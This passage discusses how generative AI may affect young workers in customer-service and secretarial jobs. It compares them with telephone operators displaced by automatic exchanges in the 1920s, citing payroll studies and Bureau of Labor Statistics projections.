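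The Stanford payroll studies seem to show the reverse of what happened to telephone operators, with young people losing out and experienced staff keeping their jobs. But the studies count young people only in exposed occupations and do not establish whether those who missed out found other work. The young women of the 1920s would also have appeared to lose out if only operators' jobs had been counted. Existing customer-service representatives may be safer for now than the operators were, because a company can reduce its staff through turnover, whereas a new automatic exchange replaced most of a city's operators at once.

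Young workers today may find it harder to move into secretarial work than the generation that followed the telephone operators. Secretarial work was growing in the 1920s, but it is now exposed to generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the United States to lose 156,200 general office clerks by 2035, along with 114,100 secretaries and administrative assistants, not counting those in legal, medical and executive offices. Revelio Labs has found that former call-centre workers who move into other office jobs usually earn less.

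Telephone operator jobs have taken a very long time to disappear. Some people still work as operators in the United States, and TechInformed reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to fall by nearly 28% by 2035 as companies install more automated phone systems.
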